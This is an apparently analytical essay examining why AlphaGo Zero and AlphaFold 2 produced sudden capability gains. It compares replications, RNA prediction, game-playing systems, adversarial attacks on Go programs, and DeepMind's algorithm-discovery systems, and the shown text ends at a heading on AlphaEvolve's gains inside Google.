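DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, one week for the main stage and four days of fine-tuning. These were third-generation TPUs, which have two cores to a chip. Google rates each chip at about 123 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved a third of that rate, which is a common assumption, the run took

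$$64 \times 0.123 \times 11 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 29 \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

or about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. AlphaGo Zero's training took nearly 60 times as much, and even Google's translation system of 2016 used more than a single AlphaFold 2 run.

The whole project used more compute than this. DeepMind trained one model to make the extra structures and then five for the contest. If all six had taken a full run, the total would be about 170 petaflop/s-days, still a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute it used on designs it dropped. But the final training run was modest for a leading laboratory in 2020, so record training compute does not explain AlphaFold 2 well, even if it helps explain AlphaGo Zero.

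Prediction-time compute explains little of the gain either. During the contest, DeepMind ran the network several times per protein with different selections from the alignment. It later found that using a single selection was about as accurate and eight times as fast, taking about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids.

The team's contribution to the gain is harder to assess. The account of the contest lists 33 authors, including David Silver from the AlphaGo project, and names 19 of them as equal contributors. DeepMind also tested the complete program automatically every day to catch any loss of accuracy, as a software company would. Christiano has this kind of effort in mind when he says that a large laboratory can pull ahead of smaller groups. No published figures compare it with what the leading academic groups spent.

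Many of AlphaFold 2's methods came from outside DeepMind. Academic biologists had worked out how to infer contacts from alignments. Attention came from language processing, as did an extra training task in which the network fills in hidden parts of the alignment. Self-distillation came from image recognition, and recycling resembles methods used in that field. A few groups had tried to predict atomic positions directly with neural networks, though less accurately than the hand-built programs of the time. The triangle operations, invariant point attention and the repeated exchange between the two tables were DeepMind's own, so Yudkowsky's guess that one could find precedents for all the parts is about half right.

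### Rebuilding it from a conference talk

After the CASP14 meeting, other researchers knew AlphaFold 2 only from a presentation. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose own entry had come second, tried to recreate it. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from the talk:

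- starting from the raw alignment instead of statistics computed from it
- attention in place of convolution
- repeated exchange between sequences and distances
- a network that refines atomic positions directly and handles rotations correctly
- training the whole system on the final structure

Their first attempts, with two linked tracks for sequences and distances, did considerably better than the laboratory's previous program. They then added a third track so that the network could also work on three-dimensional positions from the start, and accuracy rose again. Both versions had the same training data, so this second gain came from the design. From mid-May 2021, less than six months after the meeting, the three-track network, which they named RoseTTAFold, outperformed every other server on 69 medium and hard targets in CAMEO, a continuous blind test.

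RoseTTAFold still fell well short of AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues could not fit large proteins into their GPUs' memory, so they trained on two separate stretches at a time, totaling 260 amino acids. They say the gap may reflect this hardware limit on the size of their models, differences in design, or DeepMind's more intensive use of its network for each prediction.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, later scored the main programs on the same proteins. Their CAMEO22 set contains 183 structures of ordinary difficulty, and their CASP14 set has 70 harder ones. They scored whole chains, so AlphaFold 2's figure is lower than its contest result for single domains:

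| Program | Evolutionary information from | Mean GDT_TS, CAMEO22 | Mean GDT_TS, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | alignments | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| RoseTTAFold2 (2023) | alignments | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| RoseTTAFold (2021) | alignments | 71.5 | 56.2 |
| ESMFold | a language model | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | a language model | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| SimpleFold, smallest version | a language model | 74.6 | 51.3 |

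On the harder set, the first RoseTTAFold was 22 points behind AlphaFold 2. Its successor, which Baker's laboratory finished after DeepMind had published the full method, was four points behind. Outsiders could use the main ideas within months and on ordinary equipment, which supports the view that the gain came from the method. But those ideas alone gave only part of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and much of the rest must have come from details that DeepMind could not convey in a talk or from the size of the models.

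### Training on a small part of the data

DeepMind released the finished AlphaFold 2 but not the code to train it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose forecasts AlphaFold 2 had overtaken, and colleagues rebuilt the training procedure as OpenFold, which copies AlphaFold 2's design exactly. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, compares the two programs on 90 domains from the 2022 contest. OpenFold averaged 73.8 GDT_TS and AlphaFold 2 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. To save money, the group used AlphaFold 2's predictions as the extra training structures, so the replication was not wholly independent.

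OpenFold's full training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 5.7 GPU-years, less than a tenth of what ELF OpenGo had needed on older chips. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the total. If DeepMind's runs behaved similarly, it could have got a first impression of a new design after about eight hours on the hardware it used for the final run, and tested a great many designs in two years.

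Ahdritz and colleagues used these short runs to find out how much data the design needs. They measured accuracy by lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby atoms match the experiment. The network peaked at 0.83 when trained on all roughly 132,000 experimental structures. It passed 0.81 with 10,000 structures chosen at random, and reached 0.64 with 1,000.

The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 protein chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design is "100× more data efficient" than the old one. That figure is weakly supported, because the two scores come from different proteins. OpenFold's test set came from CAMEO, whose targets tend to be easier. Using a similar measure, Wang and colleagues found lower scores on the CASP14 set than on CAMEO22, by 0.04 for AlphaFold 2, 0.09 for RoseTTAFold and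 0.15 for ESMFold. All three differences are larger than the 0.02 difference on which the claim rests.

The experiment also reduced only the number of solved structures. The small training sets kept their full alignments, which contain a lot of information about structure. The early correlation methods had found contacts from alignments without using any solved structures. So the network needs surprisingly few solved structures if it has plenty of sequences. That is still strong evidence for the design, because earlier programs had the sequences too.

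In a harder test, the group removed whole types of structure from the training data. Protein chains form two common local patterns, spiral helices and flat sheets. A network trained on almost no sheets scored 0.69 on ordinary proteins, and one trained on almost no helices scored 0.71. Training on only a tenth of the known fold types lowered accuracy more than training on a similar number of randomly chosen proteins, but the network still scored 0.68. It seems to learn local patterns that recur in many proteins more than it learns complete folds.

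This ability to generalise has limits. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained without alternative structures. This version predicted 57% of the alternatives left out of its training, mostly those involving small or moderate movements, but systematically failed on proteins that can switch between two quite different folds.

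OpenFold's developers also found that in some runs, accuracy stuck at 0.30 to 0.35 for thousands of steps and then suddenly rose above 0.8. The cause appears to be the cap on large errors, which the original procedure applied to nine training batches in ten. Nearly all errors are large early in training, so the network learned very little from most batches. The group instead applied the cap to about nine proteins in ten within every batch, and all 15 of its later runs improved quickly. This change resembles the training tricks that Yudkowsky mentioned, without which a system barely works. A group that had the right architecture but gave up on a stuck run would have blamed the architecture.

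### Doing without alignments and special parts

Meta's ESMFold uses a protein language model instead of searching for related sequences. The model is a transformer trained on millions of sequences to fill in hidden amino acids. To do this well, it has to learn which positions vary together, so its parameters come to hold much of the information an alignment would provide. The rest of ESMFold keeps AlphaFold 2's pair table and triangle updates.

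It scores within two points of AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but 16 points lower on the harder one. A program can therefore predict most proteins without an alignment, though its language model still had to learn from large sequence databases. For difficult proteins, looking up the actual relatives still gives much better predictions. Language models tend to do better than alignment methods on proteins with few or no known relatives.

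SimpleFold, from Apple, also removes the pair table, the triangle updates and the special handling of rotations. What remains is a nearly standard transformer, which works much as programs that generate images do. In training, it sees a true structure $x$ mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the structure, $x - \varepsilon$. To fold a new protein, it starts from random positions at $t = 0$ and follows its predicted directions in small steps to $t = 1$. It learns about rotations by seeing training structures turned at random.

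The largest SimpleFold model has 3 billion parameters and does about as well as ESMFold, slightly worse on the easier proteins and slightly better on the harder ones. AlphaFold 2's special architecture therefore no longer seems necessary for programs that don't use alignments. SimpleFold scores 14 points below AlphaFold 2 on the harder set, probably more because it lacks alignments than because it lacks triangle updates, since ESMFold has triangle updates and trails by a similar amount.

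Scale made up for much of what Apple's researchers removed. Enlarging the model from 100 million to 3 billion parameters raised its score by about 13 points on the harder proteins and 6 on the easier ones. A medium-sized version also tended to improve with more training structures.

SimpleFold does not prove that AlphaFold 2's architecture never mattered, mainly because of those structures. Its largest version trained on about 9 million structures. Experimenters had solved only about 160,000 of them, and AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted the other 98%. SimpleFold also relies on ESMFold's language model to process the sequence. A plain network can apparently learn protein geometry from enough examples, but far too few existed in 2020, and it took a network with much of that geometry built in to produce the rest.

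## Why Go and protein structure allowed sudden gains

Go and protein structure share some features that many problems lack. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 can't have succeeded for exactly the same reasons, though, because AlphaGo Zero made its own training data and AlphaFold 2 relied on other people's. Chess, two video games and RNA structure have only some of the shared features, so they help show which ones mattered.

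### What the two problems have in common

Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. His Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), gives three criteria for a problem that suits AI: a vast number of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He puts the number of possible Go positions at 10^170 and cites an estimate that a typical protein could take 10^300 shapes.

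In his account, DeepMind's systems learn a model of the problem and use it to guide a search for the best solution. This describes AlphaGo and the first AlphaFold well but AlphaFold 2 only loosely, because AlphaFold 2's network predicts the positions of the atoms directly.

The three criteria help to explain why a program could do well at these problems, but not why it improved on earlier ones so suddenly. For that, the earlier programs must also have left a lot of room for improvement. It may help, too, if few people had worked on the problem, as Christiano says of Go. The two problems compare as follows:

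| Property | Go | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules or a fixed answer | Short, exact rules | Usually one main shape, which physical simulation had not predicted accurately |
| Source of examples | As many self-play games as the chips can produce | Around 100,000 solved proteins and billions of sequences |
| Cheap, agreed score | The winner of any game | GDT_TS, once an experiment has found the answer |
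| Room above earlier programs | From strong amateur to beyond the best professionals | From about 60 GDT_TS on the hardest targets to the limit of experimental error |
| Earlier investment | A few small teams and individuals | About 100 research groups, and decades of laboratory work |

Go and protein structure differ most in how results are scored. A Go program can determine who won any game it plays, so it can generate and label its own training data. The protein score, GDT_TS, is just as easy to calculate, but it requires a known structure, which may have taken years to find.

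### Chess and shogi

Chess has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result, and AlphaZero learned it with the same algorithm and network design as Go. But its opponent was much harder to improve on. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report a match of 1,000 games in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the other 839 against Stockfish. Counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored 57.45%, which gives a rating difference of

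$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.5745}{0.4255} \approx 52 \text{ Elo}$$

This is about half the margin in the 100-game match that DeepMind had published a year earlier.

One explanation is that chess programmers had already made most of the available improvements. Another is that draws, which narrow rating gaps, hide the difference in strength. AlphaZero won 96% of the games that had a winner. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many chess experts believe, even a perfect player couldn't have beaten Stockfish by much more as long as Stockfish kept finding the drawing moves. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of the thinking time. (The comparison is rough because Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and AlphaZero also had four TPUs.)

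AlphaZero's margin was far larger in shogi than in chess. After 12 hours of training, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a lead of about 400 Elo, compared with 52 over Stockfish. Elmo and Stockfish worked in much the same way, with an evaluation that people had tuned and a fast search. But shogi games rarely end in draws, and shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions, which chess programs had done two decades earlier. Either difference could have made the margin larger, and the results don't show which mattered more.

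In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for evaluating positions, a design that came from shogi programs, and kept their program's fast search. Learned evaluation was useful in chess even without the rest of AlphaZero's method. In a well-developed field, an idea like this can improve the leading program instead of replacing it.

### Video games with hidden information

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one character. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 in Go, and chose each time from at least 8,000 possible actions.

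AlphaZero searches by trying out moves from the exact position. A Dota player doesn't know the exact position, and OpenAI Five didn't search. Its network chose each action based on what the team had seen so far, and training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. Dota has a clear winner, but the result of a 45-minute game is little help in judging any one of 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI's researchers also rewarded the program for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say these extra rewards were important for successful training.

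The game itself served as the simulator, but it was slow and kept changing. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed so it could run more than twice as many at once. The game's owner released new versions from time to time, and the researchers kept changing their own design. To avoid restarting training, they adapted the network more than twenty times, including for a new version of the game eight days before the match with the champions.

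Berner and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute over ten months. If the estimates are comparable, that is more than three times what the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero used, but less than half of OpenAI's figure for the longest AlphaGo Zero run. So handling hidden information didn't require record compute. But OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and followed fixed scripts for tasks such as buying items. The researchers credit their success mainly to scaling up existing methods, which fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's.

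StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies, also hides much of the map. According to DeepMind (2019), its program AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. DeepMind then trained a league of programs against one another, some of which developed strategies to counter the others. League training took 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once for each program being trained. Berner and colleagues say the AlphaStar project matched or slightly exceeded the scale of their own.

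DeepMind described AlphaStar (2019), its StarCraft II system, as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any restrictions on the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players, whereas AlphaGo Zero was far above every human player. StarCraft II's hidden information seems to have made progress require more resources and left it less complete, but it didn't prevent large gains.

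### RNA, where good data is scarce

RNA is a chain of smaller molecules called nucleotides, and many RNAs fold into particular shapes, as proteins do. CASP added RNA to its contest in 2022, two years after AlphaFold 2's success, and scored the predictions partly with GDT_TS. *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* (Das, Kretsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that 42 groups submitted predictions for at least one of 12 targets. The best predictions got the overall fold right for ten targets. But the top four groups didn't use deep learning, and the groups that used it did significantly worse.

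Two years later, 65 groups submitted predictions for 42 targets involving RNA or DNA. In *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy partly by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. No prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8, and human experts again did best. After accounting for similar structures that groups could copy, Kretsch and colleagues found no notable improvement over earlier blind tests.

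Lack of data is the most common explanation for why RNA structure prediction has not made a similar jump. Schneider, Sweeney and colleagues (2023), in *When will RNA get its AlphaFold moment?*, count 6,211 RNA structures in the Protein Data Bank and 164,715 protein structures. The most detailed structures contain about 34,000 nucleotides for RNA and 42 million amino acids for proteins, or about 1,200 times as many. The main alignment collections cover 4,108 RNA families, compared with 19,632 protein families, partly because a good RNA alignment often needs manual work by an expert.

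RNA structure prediction is probably limited more by a lack of varied, accurate examples and good alignments than by the number of known structures. The RNA archive isn't much smaller than the 10,000 protein structures that were nearly enough for OpenFold, but OpenFold also had full alignments. Schneider and colleagues describe the RNA data as heavily biased and often poor in quality. The simple nucleotide pairs that form helices are easy to predict. Less common pairs largely determine how the helices fit together, but the detailed structures contain too few of them to show clear patterns.

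RNA structure might be harder to predict than protein structure even with an equally good archive, because RNA is more flexible and carries a strong electric charge. Comparisons among RNAs give more direct evidence that data matters, since predictions are usually accurate when a similar structure is already known and poor when it isn't.

A much larger contest in 2025 showed the same pattern. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, that attracted over 1,700 teams. The winning program found similar known structures and built on them, mostly without deep learning. On ten new targets that human experts had also attempted, it averaged 0.491 on a variant of TM-score, compared with 0.507 for the leading expert team, a difference that was not statistically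 significant.

Over 1,700 teams with an agreed score produced a program that roughly matched the experts, but none had a lead close to AlphaFold 2's. The teams may all have lacked DeepMind's resources, so this isn't a full test of what effort can achieve. Some results were encouraging. For example, on an artificial RNA with no known relatives, one team's modified copy of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's later program, scored 0.712, compared with 0.495 for the experts. However, the teams could see their average scores on a group of targets that included this one and improve their programs accordingly. *Has AlphaFold3 achieved success for RNA?* finds that AlphaFold 3 itself does better than most other RNA programs but has not repeated its success with proteins.

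### Superhuman programs with large gaps

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human Go player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

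The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

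One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Others have used the same idea against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

Elo ratings can't represent these results because they place all players on a single scale. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so any ranking contradicts at least one of these results. A rating reflects a program's average performance and is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent looking for a weakness.

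Go should be a good place to repair such a weakness, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out. The programs are already far above human level, an attacker can make only legal moves, and people can easily teach beginners to avoid the trap. They tested three defences, all of which failed against newly trained adversaries:

- **Practising the trap.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from positions like those in the attack. KataGo then defended well against the original adversary. But a new one used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary beat an earlier version with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
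- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the final KataGo, and it won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move.
- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the problem. The new program reached professional level and fell for the same kind of ring.

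Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself always meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so if neither side ever tries to capture a ring, neither learns that a ring can be in danger. The rules give the correct result of every game, but the program learns only from the positions its games reach. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited games, it can therefore miss something that human beginners learn easily.

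Wang and colleagues suggest that training many different programs against one another, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, may leave fewer such gaps but takes more compute. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. When OpenAI let the public play it for four days, it lost 42 of 7,257 games, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Four days of public play is a much weaker test than play against a program trained to find weaknesses, so OpenAI Five may have had similar gaps that nobody found.

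### Which properties a jump seems to need

A good supply of examples seems the condition most likely to be necessary. By 2022 RNA researchers had an agreed score, plenty of room for improvement and AlphaFold 2's published design to copy, but they lacked good data, and no comparable jump followed. This evidence comes largely from RNA alone, and RNA structure may also be harder to predict. The source of the examples doesn't seem to matter, since Go, chess and the video games had simulators, while protein researchers had their archive and sequences.

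A clear score is probably necessary too, but these cases can't prove it because all of them had one. The main reason to believe it is that a network can't improve unless something corrects it, such as a game's result, a solved structure, or an automatic check on a proof or code. RNA shows that a score isn't enough, and Dota 2 shows that the score may need additions before a program can learn from it.

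Almost by definition, a large measured gain requires room for improvement over the best earlier program. That room depends on how performance is measured as well as on the problem. In chess, for example, draws limit how large a gain can be measured.

Exact, unchanging rules and full information seem helpful but not necessary. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions without either, and AlphaFold 2 had no exact rules for working out a protein's shape, so it learned from examples instead. Hassabis's list includes a vast number of possible solutions, but that doesn't distinguish the problems that saw sudden gains from those that didn't, because chess and RNA have it too.

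Sudden gains also seem easier in a field that has had little investment, but they don't seem to require it. AlphaFold 2 pulled far ahead in a contest with nearly 100 groups. RNA structure prediction had no regular blind contest until 2010, sixteen years after protein structure prediction got one, and the surge of interest after 2020 has not yet produced a similar jump. Neglect may leave easy gains for newcomers, but it can also mean that nobody has collected the data they would need.

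## AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve in algorithm discovery

After AlphaZero, DeepMind applied search and learning to algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev (2023) for faster ways to sort short lists, and AlphaEvolve (2025) for improvements to almost any program that a computer can score. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026), which takes the same approach to an old sorting method, explains that the network only has to learn where to look, because the checking is done by exact mathematics and by running the program.

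AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve work on problems where a perfect verifier automatically tests whether an answer is correct, and they can make as many practice attempts as the chips can run. If these conditions were enough for sudden jumps in capability, the three systems should have produced some.

### Multiplying matrices as a game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To find one entry of the product of two matrices, one multiplies a row of the first by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the results. With 2×2 matrices, each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his products:

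$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
p_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})\\
p_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
& & p_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})
\end{aligned}$$

The four entries of the answer are then sums and differences of these products:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= p_5+p_4-p_2+p_6 & c_{12} &= p_1+p_2\\
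c_{21} &= p_3+p_6 & c_{22} &= p_5+p_7+p_1-p_3
\end{aligned}$$

In $p_1+p_2$, for example, the two terms containing $a_{11}b_{22}$ cancel, which leaves $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, the correct value of $c_{12}$.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it saves no work when the entries are single numbers. But the formulas still hold when each entry is a matrix, and adding large matrices takes far less work than multiplying them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Using the method recursively on $N \times N$ matrices reduces the work from about $N^3$ to about $N^{2.81}$.

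Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaTensor searches for such methods. They represent the task as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones. For 2×2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, and a cell contains 1 if a particular entry of $A$ times a particular entry of $B$ belongs in a particular entry of the answer. A method with $R$ multiplications is a way of writing the table as a sum of $R$ simple pieces:

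$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

The list $u$ gives the combination of entries from $A$, $v$ the combination from $B$, and $w$ the entries of the answer that the product is added to. For Strassen's $p_1$, they are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

In the game, the player starts with the full table and subtracts one piece per move, losing a point each time. The game ends when every cell is zero. The subtracted pieces then add up to the original table, so they form a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

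AlphaTensor plays this game with AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search, but DeepMind had to add a lot to it. A position usually has more than 10^12 possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the network samples some moves instead of rating them all. The game also has no opponent. An untrained network playing Go against itself still wins about half its games, but here it would presumably almost never reduce the table to zeros.

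DeepMind therefore made 5 million exercises by adding random pieces together, and trained the network to recover the pieces. It also rewrote each table in about 100,000 equivalent forms, since a solution to any one of them solves the original. Fawzi and colleagues say these additions and a specialised network greatly improved on a plain AlphaZero. Training also used a lot of compute, with 1,600 machines playing games on TPUs for a week.

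### AlphaTensor's records and a quick reply

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found over 14,000 essentially different methods with 49 multiplications but none with fewer. It did reduce the count for some other sizes in ordinary arithmetic, for example from 80 to 76 when multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one.

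In October 2022, AlphaTensor also lowered the record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. In December, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) reported in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* that they had already responded with a method that takes 95, along with new 47-multiplication methods for 4×4 matrices.

They used no neural network. Their program takes a correct method and makes small changes that keep it correct. If two pieces share a list, for example, it can apply the identity

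$$a\otimes b\otimes c + a\otimes b'\otimes c' = a\otimes(b+b')\otimes c + a\otimes b'\otimes(c'-c)$$

This flip leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but after many flips two pieces sometimes merge into one. The program doesn't need to evaluate half-finished answers, because every method it visits is complete and correct.

The contest wasn't entirely even, since by then anyone could study or start from the methods DeepMind had published. But flips kept producing records as other researchers added new kinds of steps or restricted the search to symmetrical methods. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) lists several of these later improvements for 5×5 matrices and one for 6×6.

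### AlphaDev and short sorts

AlphaDev plays a similar game with machine instructions, a processor's basic steps, such as copying a number or comparing two. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that each move adds one instruction to a program. The computer then runs the unfinished program on test lists, and AlphaDev earns points if the program puts numbers in the right places and if it is short or fast. A list of three numbers has so few possible orderings that the computer can test them all.

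AlphaDev had to beat sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that people had refined for decades. It sorted three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it matched the existing 28 instructions.

One of the savings is in the three-number sort, where the standard program finds the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so finding the smaller of A and B is enough.

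DeepMind translated the new sorts into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a standard library that millions of people use. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to those routines in over a decade. The new code was up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. To sort a long list, a program repeatedly splits it into shorter ones and uses these routines only on the shortest, so most of its work stays the same.

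Saving instructions probably contributed little even to the 70% speedup. The version DeepMind gave the library for sorting five numbers has 43 instructions, only 7% fewer than the sorting network. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit the absence of branches, which are points where the processor must choose between two paths and loses time if it guesses wrong. Sorting networks already had no branches, so the library could have gained part of the speedup by adopting one.

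DeepMind also tested an older method, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the ones that improve it. This method failed when it started from scratch. When it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev at sorting three, four and five numbers and needed less compute. AlphaDev did better on routines that accept lists of varying length, where the shortest program is not always the fastest. Its programs for these routines ran 4 to 6% faster than the human versions, and the older method did not match them even when it started from a good human program.

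In July 2023, a month after DeepMind's paper, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presented a plain C++ routine for sorting three numbers, found without reinforcement learning. It was about 6% faster than AlphaDev's in one run of the author's benchmark, with one compiler. Mankowitz and colleagues had checked by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions exists, but their search presumably covered only the kinds of instruction that AlphaDev could use.

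### Language models that edit programs

AlphaEvolve has less in common with AlphaZero. It has no tree search, and its neural networks are general language models that don't change during the search. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that gives any version a score. The system then repeats these steps:

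1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for a better version. (DeepMind used Gemini 2.0 Flash for quantity and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas.)
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, and the result goes into the database.

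The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Language models often generate code that doesn't work, but this does little harm because the evaluator gives it a low score.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from small models and could change only 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions and can change hundreds of lines. Much of this progress seems to come from better language models. In DeepMind's ablations, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse with only a small model, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models.

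For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a standard program that searches for ways to break up the table, rather than writing the multiplication methods directly. The improved versions set new records for 14 matrix sizes, reducing the number of multiplications by 1% to 5%. For 5×5 matrices, they only matched the record of 93. AlphaEvolve, a general tool, thus went further than AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built for this one task.

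### Whether 48 was new

AlphaEvolve multiplied two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind called this the first improvement on Strassen in that setting after 56 years, and the claim needs some care, because people had been able to multiply such matrices with 48 multiplications since the 1960s. Shmuel Winograd's method from 1968 relies on the identity

$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)-x_1x_2-y_1y_2$$

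The product $x_1x_2$ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so one can calculate it once and reuse it for every column. Each of the 16 entries of the answer then takes two new multiplications, and each of the four rows and four columns takes two more, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48 multiplications.

The identity assumes that $x_2y_2 = y_2x_2$, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Winograd's method therefore doesn't work on blocks, so one can't apply it recursively to speed up larger multiplications. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such methods exist. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks. Applying it recursively through five levels to multiply 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since $(48/49)^5 \approx 0.90$.

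Dumas and colleagues also mention in a footnote that someone had already announced a similar result, which may be a closer precedent. If that result works on blocks too, AlphaEvolve was not first.

Within about a month, Dumas and colleagues used algebra to make the language model's method more useful. Their change of coordinates turns its complex numbers into ordinary fractions, so it works in any arithmetic where one can divide by 2. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* followed in 2026, again using 48 multiplications.

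### Gains inside Google

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers, and Novikov and colleagues report these gains:

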